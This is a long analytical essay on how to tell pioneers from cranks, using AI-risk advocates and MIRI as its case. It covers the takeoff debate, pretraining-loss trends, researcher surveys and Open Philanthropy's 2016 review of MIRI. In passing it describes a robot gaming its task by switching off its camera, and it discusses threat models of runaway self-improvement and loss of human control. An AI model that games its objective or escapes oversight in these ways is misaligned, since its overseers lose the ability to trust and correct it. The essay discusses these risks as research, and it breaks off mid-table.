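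### The 2008 debate and the 2022 verdict, as of December 2026

Garfinkel judged the 2008 debate by what had happened up to 2022. Evidence from the four years since then strengthens some parts of his verdict and weakens others.

| Point in dispute | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hanson in 2008 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A small team might need little | More important than Yudkowsky thought | Clearly favors Hanson |
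| Source of ability | A few deep insights | A large store of knowledge | Mostly favors Hanson, since training takes vast amounts of data |
| Number of leaders | One project pulls far ahead | Gains spread widely | So far favors Hanson |
| Speed | A sudden leap once AI can redesign itself | Below 1 percent for such a leap | Unsettled, though progress has sped up |

Hanson's specific example of how to build up knowledge was poor. He praised Cyc, a project to enter facts into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points. Yudkowsky maintains that history has favored his side.

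The newest evidence about speed comes from *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. *Pretraining loss* is the average logarithmic score of those predictions with the minus sign removed, so a lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the company's own unpublished code. Pachocki also said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

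Researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) points out that people who had claimed that pretraining had stopped improving were wrong.

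The figures look like a point in favor of Yudkowsky, who expected smooth trends to break. But there are other explanations:

- **A backlog.** gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms.
- **A measurement problem.** Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and newer models divide text into different pieces, which can change the score. The blog doubts that this explains the whole drop.
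- **A narrow measure.** Loss covers only pretraining. The same blog notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, even though the models became much more capable through later training.

The last point matters for scoring predictions because loss isn't the same as ability. Two broader indexes of what AI systems can do show no matching break in 2026. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use long answers, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The day before, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and listed drawbacks of using loss to decide when companies should slow down.

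AI ability has accelerated too, but less dramatically. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar change in three of four measures, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024, and that Anthropic did the same in late 2025 and has now overtaken OpenAI. This fits Hanson's picture, in which rivals soon acquire each other's advances, better than one in which a single project leaves everyone behind.

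The evidence for Garfinkel's verdict on the basement team is therefore stronger now. The leading systems come from large companies with enormous computing resources, and at least two of them are close in capability. The forecasts about nanotechnology and the institute's own AI had already failed, and that has not changed.

His verdict on sudden takeoff needs more revision. In 2022 he thought Yudkowsky's prediction was very likely to fail, partly because AI had developed gradually for a decade and many researchers no longer found the arguments for a sudden takeoff convincing. Since then progress has sped up, and researchers are again seriously debating whether AI could improve itself in a runaway process. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers one reason it might not, estimates that the effect is small, and asks AI companies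 for the data that would settle the question. A reader in December 2026 should consider a fast takeoff more likely than Garfinkel did, but should still regard the extreme version from 2008 as unsupported, in which economic output grows by many orders of magnitude within days or weeks.

This doesn't justify Yudkowsky's near-certainty about extinction. We can score only a few of his forecasts. He won one bit from Christiano, and he lost bets on the Higgs boson and AlphaGo. He took the Higgs bet at even odds, which implies that he gave the actual result at most a 50 percent chance and so lost at least one bit on that forecast alone. Neither these forecasts nor the new loss figures are about whether people can control a superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If nobody could predict that, it is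 hard to see how anyone could use the loss curve to justify a 99 percent chance of extinction, or a 1 percent chance.

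## Checking whether mainstream researchers join

Many forecasts about a neglected question can't be checked for years. In the meantime, someone evaluating an outsider can see whether capable people from neighboring fields have examined the outsider's argument and joined the work.

Seeking out mainstream researchers is a good sign because they can overrule the founder. If a respected professor joins a small group and then says its main research plan is hopeless, donors and students will probably believe the professor. Someone who mostly wants to protect a theory has good reason to avoid that risk.

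Joining can also damage the recruit's reputation. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) explains why AI researchers had a particular reason to be careful. During the "AI winters," the field was known for promising more than it could deliver. Academics responded by emphasizing rigorous results and avoiding predictions, so a professor who worried publicly about superintelligent machines in 2014 risked sounding like the researchers who had overpromised.

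### Trying and succeeding

Outsiders control whether they try to recruit researchers, but not whether anyone joins. Suppose 60 percent of pioneers and 30 percent of cranks make a serious attempt. Of those who try, 40 percent of the pioneers and 4 percent of the cranks win over several good researchers. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratios are:

| What the outsider does | Likelihood ratio |
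|---|---|
| Never seriously tries | 40 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.57 |
| Tries and fails | (60 ÷ 30) × (60 ÷ 96) = 1.25 |
| Tries and succeeds | (60 ÷ 30) × (40 ÷ 4) = 20 |

Failing to recruit mainstream researchers hardly changes the odds that someone is a pioneer rather than a crank, because most pioneers fail at this too. Researchers may stay away because they are busy, have no funding for the work, or dislike the person asking.

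Plenty of cranks write to professors, so the judge has to decide what counts as a serious attempt to recruit them. An attempt is serious if the founder gives recruits control over something that matters, such as the research agenda or the budget, rather than just asking for their signatures. Later, the judge can check whether the recruits changed anything the founder cared about.

### The Singularity Institute's early outreach

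Open Philanthropy understood that the Singularity Institute had spent its first years mostly on writing for the public, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. These activities could make AI researchers aware of the value alignment problem, but they gave researchers little power over what the institute did. Muehlhauser conceded in 2012 that the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements.

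The research workshops that followed were a more serious attempt, because mathematicians and computer scientists could find errors in the institute's technical work. But the institute had chosen the problems, which were highly theoretical and far from what most AI researchers did. By 2016, only one member of the institute's staff, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience with machine learning, according to Open Philanthropy.

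An observer in 2010 should therefore have concluded little from the lack of mainstream recruits. It was some evidence against the institute, which had made only a modest effort, but almost none against the idea that the value alignment problem deserved study.

### Researchers take up the question, 2014 to 2016

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was the most important early recruit. He co-wrote the standard AI textbook, whose 2009 edition had already discussed Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI. In May 2014, Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, warned in a newspaper article that people were not taking the risks of superintelligent machines seriously enough.

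Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer and was praised by public figures, among others. Later that year, Russell commented on the dangers of AI on the website Edge. Open Philanthropy cites his comment as a case of a mainstream AI researcher specifically agreeing that there was a value alignment problem. The comment was much more informative than general praise for the book, because Russell knew the technical subject and endorsed a definite claim.

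In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with technological dangers, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet with people who had been warning about AI for years. An open letter released afterward called for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and said that such systems must do what people want. Thousands of people eventually signed it.

The letter did not endorse Bostrom's argument. Karnofsky took the conference as further evidence that experts had no hidden objection, but even he called the letter "broad in its statements." Yann LeCun signed it, although he has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity. Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to take the 2023 survey because of its slant, also signed. Someone could sign because they wanted safer self-driving cars. The letter did make it less embarrassing to talk about AI safety,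 but counting its signers as converts to Bostrom's view would have been a bad mistake.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from June 2016, is better evidence because its authors did technical work on the question, turning the general worry into problems that machine-learning researchers could experiment on. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or switch off its camera so that it no longer sees any mess. In both cases, the robot follows its instructions in a way its owner wouldn't want, like the machine in Wiener's 1960 warning that wins a worthless victory. The paper argued that people could study such accidents without discussing extreme scenarios.

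MIRI (2016) lists the paper's six authors as Christopher Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Dario Amodei and John Schulman of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. They worked at some of the best places in the field, but they hadn't all come to the subject independently. Amodei and Steinhardt had taken part in the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, so the group wasn't a random sample of strong researchers in the field.

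The newcomers also changed the research. Much of the field that grew up after 2016 worked on machine-learning systems like those in the paper, while MIRI had spent years on abstract questions about ideal reasoning. In May 2016 MIRI announced that it would add a machine-learning agenda. The recruits accepted the founders' question but put aside much of their approach, which is good evidence that the question did not depend on its founders.

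Alexander expected the founders to get little credit for this. In *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, he joked that future textbooks would praise Russell for discovering AI risk single-handedly and remember the earlier advocates as "silly people writing fanfiction."

### When the founders put people off

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 but thought MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways." It thought this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy also mentioned instances of unprofessional behavior by MIRI staff that carried similar risks.

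This was an impression, with no count of the researchers MIRI had put off. But Open Philanthropy had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it was explaining a grant to MIRI and let MIRI's staff review the text before publication. The warm reception of *Superintelligence* also supports the impression, since Karnofsky thought the book's message was much the same as MIRI's. However, the book may also have been better received because Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher and AI had become more capable by 2014.

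If MIRI's manner drove people away, the lack of recruits before 2014 was even weaker evidence against the argument. The manner still matters when judging MIRI, because contempt for colleagues is one of Gardner's signs of a crank.

Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with being among the first to describe the value alignment problem in great detail, in writing from as early as 2001. It thought MIRI had inspired or assisted a number of researchers who went on to do useful work. MIRI may therefore have attracted some people to the problem while driving others away, and nobody knows which group was larger.

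### Professors and laureates who back fringe causes

Luc Montagnier shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering HIV. The next year he published a claim that highly diluted solutions of bacterial DNA give off electromagnetic signals, and he later defended Benveniste's discredited work on dilution. Kary Mullis, who won the 1993 chemistry prize for inventing a way to copy DNA, denied that anyone had shown HIV causes AIDS.

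Alexander gives more examples in *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*. Michael Behe, who argues against Darwinian evolution, and Daryl Bem, who reported evidence that people can sense the future, are both professors. Andrew Wakefield, who claimed that a vaccine was linked to autism, was a doctor who had published immunology research. Alexander classes the work of all three as "crackpot".

Almost any cause can find a few mainstream researchers to support it. If only one professor in 500 would support a particular false theory, a campaign that reached 20,000 professors could collect 40 signatures, even though 99.8 percent of them rejected it. A list of impressive supporters has the same flaw as a list of vindicated outsiders, because it leaves out everyone who said no.

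It helps to ask whether the supporters are talking about their own subject. Montagnier was a virologist making claims that chemists and physicists had strong reasons to reject. Russell was talking about how AI systems pursue goals, which he had studied for decades. But even he had no special knowledge of how a superintelligent machine would behave, since nobody had built one. The judge also needs to know what share of researchers agree, which only a survey can show.

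### What the surveys found

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Median 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Median of at least 5 percent |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Median of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording |
| 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | 54 percent saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent about equal, 9 percent more risks |
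| 2026 | 272 international experts | Catastrophic risks far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate |
| November 2026 | AI researchers | More than half wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development |

The first three surveys belong to one series, led by Katja Grace. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median chance of extinction or something similar has been at least 5 percent every time. It was already that high in 2016, when far fewer well-known researchers were warning about AI in public. Some of the apparent recruits may therefore have been saying publicly what they already half believed. The series began two years after *Superintelligence*, so it can't show whether the book changed their minds.

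The median also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that on one version of the question in 2023, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures. Sixty-eight percent of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance has good reason to want research on preventing it, but doesn't share Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

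Only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted took the 2023 survey. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction. If 20 percent of the worried and 13 percent of the others reply, the respondents will be 60 worried people and 91 others, making the worried share about 40 percent instead of 30. AI Impacts thinks this kind of bias is probably small, because the invitation hid the topic and respondents were paid. Self-selection can be much stronger elsewhere. Before a public event on AI extinction at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent on a question adapted from the 2023 survey.

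The 2024 survey, by a team at University College London, gave a very different impression. The team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, suggests that most researchers aren't concerned. Few named existential risk as their main worry, and the figures in Tech Brew (2025) show that most were optimistic or neutral about AI overall. This is compatible with Grace's results, since a person can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

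Grace criticizes the London survey for its 4 percent response rate and for apparently leaving out a fifth of the completed answers. She runs the rival survey, so she isn't neutral, but a low response rate is still a weakness. The London team also surveyed people in the summer of 2024, before companies released models that reason at length before answering.

The newest results suggest more concern, though they aren't directly comparable. The 272 experts took part in a *Delphi study*, in which people give their judgments over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the others' responses. MIT Sloan reports that the experts rated catastrophic risks from AI far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports the November survey. Wanting to slow down is a stronger position than wanting more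 research, but a researcher could want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or lost jobs and still consider extinction unlikely.

### Hinton, Bengio and the people who remain unconvinced

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun thinks this fear is misguided. Their eminence and knowledge of the technology therefore don't settle whether the fear is justified.

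Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Comparing him to Montagnier is weak, though a skeptic could do so because Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. Hinton is talking about a technology he helped invent, and many other specialists share a milder version of his concern.

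In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio urged researchers at the leading AI companies to quit. He argued that safety work there was failing to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He did not expect governments to regulate AI adequately in time, and he rejected the argument that each company or country has to get to self-improving AI before its rivals do. He acknowledged that researchers have a good reason to stay, because company staff have far more information and resources than the public.

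Other worried researchers have chosen to stay. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development could speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow it down. Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, signed it. So did Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote of "the coming intelligence explosion," using Good's phrase from 1965. For years Christiano had been one of Yudkowsky's main critics on how suddenly AI would take off. In September he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

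The recruits disagree about what to do, so they aren't just following a founder. They also don't all support the same claim. In October 2026, 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter asking for an international regulator and for companies to disclose AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Like the 2015 letter, this letter could attract people who think extinction is very unlikely.

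Some critics think the warnings serve the companies. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A warning about a product's enormous power can also advertise it, so employees may risk less by speaking up than a professor did in 2014. But the industry did not invent the idea, since Wiener and Good published their warnings decades before these companies existed. Employees who ask for a slowdown or quit could also hurt themselves or their employers.

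Other critics, quoted by Scientific American, say that speculation about extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes, including discrimination and threats to privacy and labor rights. This objection is about priorities, and it could be right even if the danger of extinction is real.

### What changed their minds

If the early advocates' arguments won people over, that is evidence the arguments can withstand specialists' scrutiny. Russell is the best example. He knew of Yudkowsky's work by 2009 and spoke out before recent advances had alarmed most of his colleagues, although he may have reached his view largely on his own.

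Bengio, by contrast, says he had heard colleagues argue that they were building something unsafe, but he played down their arguments because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he realized that AI was much further along than he had assumed. Hinton also said he had changed his mind about how soon AI would surpass people.

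A judge who has already counted fast AI progress in the early advocates' favor shouldn't count it again because it also persuaded Hinton and Bengio. Progress shows the danger may be closer, but it doesn't show that AI systems will be uncontrollable. Bengio's explanation of his earlier doubts is useful because people seldom admit to motivated reasoning (believing what suits them). But it is one person's memory, and it doesn't show that LeCun disagrees for the same reason.

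According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by 2026 it had become very hard to find a specific task that AI researchers were sure AI would not manage soon. Some researchers expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but seemed to live as before. Someone trying to tell pioneers from cranks may therefore learn less from researchers' agreement on a survey than from what they do with their careers.

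Money probably attracted some recruits too. Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research soon after the Puerto Rico conference, and Open Philanthropy began funding the field. According to MIRI, by mid-2016 Open Philanthropy had made grants to Russell and the Future of Life Institute and wanted to support work related to *Concrete Problems*, four of whose authors were Open Philanthropy technical advisers. Someone who joined after that may have done so because they were convinced or because they needed a grant.

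Dates help separate these possibilities. Russell had stated his view publicly about two years before he received his grant, so the money can't explain it. Bengio turned to AI risk after ChatGPT came out and founded his nonprofit, LawZero, only in 2025. Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million to its work, so he now has an institutional reason to want people to leave the companies, but he didn't have one when he changed his mind.

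It also matters whether researchers can accept the funding and still disagree. Open Philanthropy's early grants included one to Hanson, the best-known critic of the idea that an AI could suddenly take over. But the funding wasn't independent of the early advocates, since Open Philanthropy says that conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to look into AI risk. Some researchers who never spoke to MIRI may therefore have entered the field because MIRI had helped persuade a funder.

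## Commissioning a review when nobody is clearly qualified

It can take years to see whether mainstream researchers join an outsider's work. A funder who has to decide sooner can pay capable people to review the work. This is routine in an established field, because editors and grantmakers know who the specialists are. When a question belongs to no field, the only people who fully understand the work may be the outsider's own colleagues.

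Open Philanthropy had this problem in 2016, when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Karnofsky, its executive director, had dropped his skepticism about the value alignment problem, but MIRI's research could still be a poor way to solve it. Open Philanthropy described at length how it tried to evaluate the research.

### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Several people then examined them:

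- **Four technical advisors.** Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei shared the four written papers, with two of them reading each one.
- **Eight outside reviewers.** Seven computer science professors and a graduate student judged the written papers. Only one of them read the most specialized paper, because it was hard to find anyone with the right background.
- **One staff member.** Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI program, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research would make AI safer. He and Christiano also reviewed the fifth result, which MIRI had not yet written up and presented to them in person.

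The staff and advisors then met for a day to discuss what they thought.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the two groups of reviewers different questions. His email appears in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. He asked the outside reviewers whether the results were new, hard to get and well argued, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning. He asked the advisors how much progress the papers made on MIRI's own agenda, regardless of the agenda's merit, and then to what extent more work of this kind would reduce the risks of AI.

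Other funders should copy this separation, because a professor can judge a proof without an opinion about superintelligent machines. The two judgments can also differ. One advisor thought a paper on self-checking programs looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research."

### What the papers were about

MIRI was trying to describe how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions, in the hope that engineers could eventually build AI systems whose reasoning they understood. Four of the five results concerned *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that a person could work out in principle but hasn't had time to. For example, nobody knows whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7. Under standard probability theory, the chance is either 0 or 1 because the digit is fixed, but a sensible person would say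 about 1 in 10.

One paper gave a method for keeping such probabilities consistent, so that the chances of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. Another was about learning from patterns when answers arrive late. If the answer to question *n* takes eⁿ steps to arrive, only six answers have come in by step 1,000, and a forecaster can hardly tell which method of prediction is working. A third, still a rough draft, was about approximating answers to questions that take too long to solve exactly. The unwritten result, *logical induction*, combined the abilities from the first two papers, which had been hard to reconcile.

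The remaining paper was about programs that check their own replacements. Suppose a program may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version, it needs a proof that the new version will obey the rule too, including when choosing its own successor. Gödel's theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system this powerful can't prove its own consistency. MIRI's researchers used a proof assistant to build chains of such checks as long as they liked, although longer chains required stronger mathematical assumptions.

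### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research the funder might support. Open Philanthropy considered the second conclusion especially tentative. The reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on self-checking programs, whose outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

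The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have been much more productive. They also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 for one year. Staff thought they could defend any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million. They gave something partly because their assessment might be wrong and partly to recognize MIRI's early work on the value alignment problem. MIRI's staff had also spent a lot of time on the review.

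In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), two outside reviewers disagreed sharply about how long it would take to derive the main results of the paper on late answers. One said any competent graduate student could do it "in a day or two." The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. The second reviewer had found gaps in the proof, and MIRI later posted clarifications. Soares said that MIRI had finished its original proof in less than a week. Both reviewers may therefore have been roughly right, one about finding the idea and the other about proving it properly, a distinction that averaging their estimates would have hidden.

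The two advisors who read the paper on self-checking programs also disagreed about its promise. One called it fairly typical of safety research, and the other called it less promising than usual. But both doubted that practical AI systems would run into the problem it addressed. Soares replied that MIRI didn't expect advanced AI to work by proving theorems, and used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying how to reason with limited computing power. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people could make advanced AI safe without understanding its reasoning in a principled way, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first, neither of which professors can settle by checking proofs.

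Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisors and had thought about these topics the longest. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better, but he had also collaborated with MIRI. When the best-informed reviewer also has the closest ties to the outsider, a funder should ask for reasons that the other reviewers can check.

### Who picks the work

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor papers by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new employee would contribute. Older papers might also have involved Christiano, which would have created a conflict of interest. These are good reasons, but someone who wants to know what a group is capable of needs to see its best work.

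MIRI had also submitted a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which appeared at a leading AI conference. Soares gave it at least a 40 percent chance of a good outside review, higher than he gave any of the papers Open Philanthropy sent out. Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet some of the other criteria.

Soares had thought of the papers on consistency and late answers as a single result, because the interesting discovery was that the simplest methods for the two tasks conflicted. The outside reviewers judged the papers separately. A funder can avoid this by letting the group under review choose one or two items and explain in a page how they fit together. The funder can then pick another item at random to see what the group's ordinary work is like.

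Gregory Lewis, who wrote the defense of epistemic modesty, criticized the selection in the comments on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, saying he would have sent whichever papers academics would rate highest. Soares called the choice an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that these papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical ability, but thought its staff had taken him to mean only that the outside reviews would be weak evidence.

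### MIRI's predictions

Before sending the papers out, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the reviews. His probabilities for the outside reviewers were:

| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking programs | 10% | 65% | 25% | Favorable |
| Consistent probabilities | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed |
| Late answers | 8% | 57% | 35% | Neither was impressed, and one found gaps in the proof |
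| Approximate answers (draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

Soares was right that most of the work would not impress people. His worst prediction was for the paper on self-checking programs, where he lost 3.3 bits on the logarithmic score. He would have lost 1.6 bits by giving each outcome an equal chance.

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was exactly right, unimpressed reviews were no evidence about MIRI's progress. But suppose progress makes some difference, and a reviewer has a 20 percent chance of being impressed if MIRI has made real progress and a 5 percent chance if it hasn't. An unimpressed review then has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 95, or about 0.84, and hardly counts against MIRI. A favorable review has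 a ratio of 4. So anyone who accepts the prediction should largely ignore lukewarm reviews but take an enthusiastic one seriously.

The warning was mostly fair. Soares gave it in advance, at the funder's request, and put numbers on it. He also said what would surprise him, such as a serious technical flaw, or an advisor who understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty but still thought the paper on consistent probabilities was irrelevant to it. These commitments made it harder to explain away every bad review.

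Yudkowsky's comments before the review are harder to defend. He wrote that techniques useful for safe AI would probably have such simple cores that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that," whereas difficult proofs would show that MIRI was still "flailing around." On that view, a reviewer's judgment that the work is too easy can't count against MIRI. Yudkowsky may be right that simple ideas matter most, but if so, a funder needs a test that doesn't depend on how difficult the work seems.

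*My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) suggested one. Dewey had found no case in which anyone had used a complete theoretical description of this kind to explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought that attempts to do so would be very informative, and that success was the most likely way for him to become more optimistic.

Lewis objected that Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had spent 100 hours on its agenda. If even Dewey remained unconvinced because he lacked background, Lewis argued, MIRI seemed "more like a mystical tradition than a research group." Soares admitted that the gap between him and Dewey had surprised him, and he blamed his own explanations. Partway through the review, Dewey had written down what he thought MIRI meant, and Soares found many misunderstandings. Asking Dewey to restate the argument in the first week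 would have caught them earlier.

### How much one enthusiastic review should count

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after deciding against a $3 million grant the year before. The main reason for the change was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

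MIRI's own warning implies that an enthusiastic review should change a funder's mind. With the invented likelihood ratio of 4, it would raise a 5 percent chance that the research was very valuable to about 17 percent. But lukewarm reviews count too. If five other equally qualified people had read the same work and been unimpressed, each with a ratio of 0.84, the combined ratio would fall to about 1.7 and the chance to about 8 percent. A funder that keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast, so it should record how many people it asks. The earlier outside reviewers had read other papers, so their opinions were only indirect evidence about logical induction.

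Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research also changed less than the size of the grant suggests. Its advisors' views, on balance, still left it skeptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, and a small chance of a very large benefit can justify a grant. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

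In his 2017 essay, Dewey estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that this research would significantly help people build safe AI, assuming it matured and other safety research continued. He wanted somebody to keep working on it in case it proved more important than it seemed, but he was ambivalent about helping MIRI expand.

Dewey treated other researchers' lack of interest as real evidence against the agenda. The reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, so they hadn't simply failed to understand them, and some of MIRI's other topics had attracted researchers. But he also gave MIRI's work on decision theory as a counterexample. He was fairly sure it was a major advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers supported it, and he relied mostly on a very small number who had studied it seriously. A few careful readers can therefore outweigh general indifference,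 provided their opinions don't all come from the same source.

Lewis had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favorable. He lost, and the money went to MIRI.

### What became of the research

In 2017, MIRI started another set of research projects, which Open Philanthropy's review hadn't covered, to find a new basis for building AI that people could make safe, without relying on standard machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares says this effort had "largely failed." He wasn't sure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. The work Open Philanthropy had reviewed did somewhat better, and a revised version of the rough draft on approximate answers appeared in a logic journal in 2020.

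MIRI began scaling back its research on the value alignment problem in late 2020 and turned to communications and governance in 2023, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) explains that MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about anyone solving the problem in time. It now had more hope that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

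In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the team behind the agenda that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. It praised the team's work but said AI was advancing so fast that Soares and Yudkowsky doubted such research would produce significant results in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of work for over a month. An employee commenting on MIRI's (2025) fundraiser still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of how AI systems act as agents.

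The advisors' warning about deep learning has held up well. They said the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and MIRI later lost confidence in that research largely because time seemed short. This doesn't show that the theory was wrong, or that it would have been useless if AI had advanced more slowly.

Open Philanthropy also couldn't learn much from the 2016 review about the work its later money would fund. When it gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, the projects from 2017 had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. MIRI kept most of its research private by default and warned that its public work was unrepresentative. A funder in that position can ask for a confidential presentation like the one MIRI gave Dewey and Christiano in 2016 on its unpublished result.

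## Weighing the markers and deciding what to do

A funder deciding what to do can use Bayes' rule to weigh the reviews, forecasts and exchanges with critics they have collected. But nobody has measured how much more often pioneers show any of these markers than cranks do, so all the likelihood ratios below are guesses for illustration. Writing the guesses down lets a judge see which of them the conclusion depends on, and lets someone who disagrees change one.

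### Combining the markers

Suppose a judge finds that no expert has examined an outsider's claim, and starts with odds of 1 to 10 that the outsider is a pioneer.

| What the judge finds | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterward |
|---|---|---|
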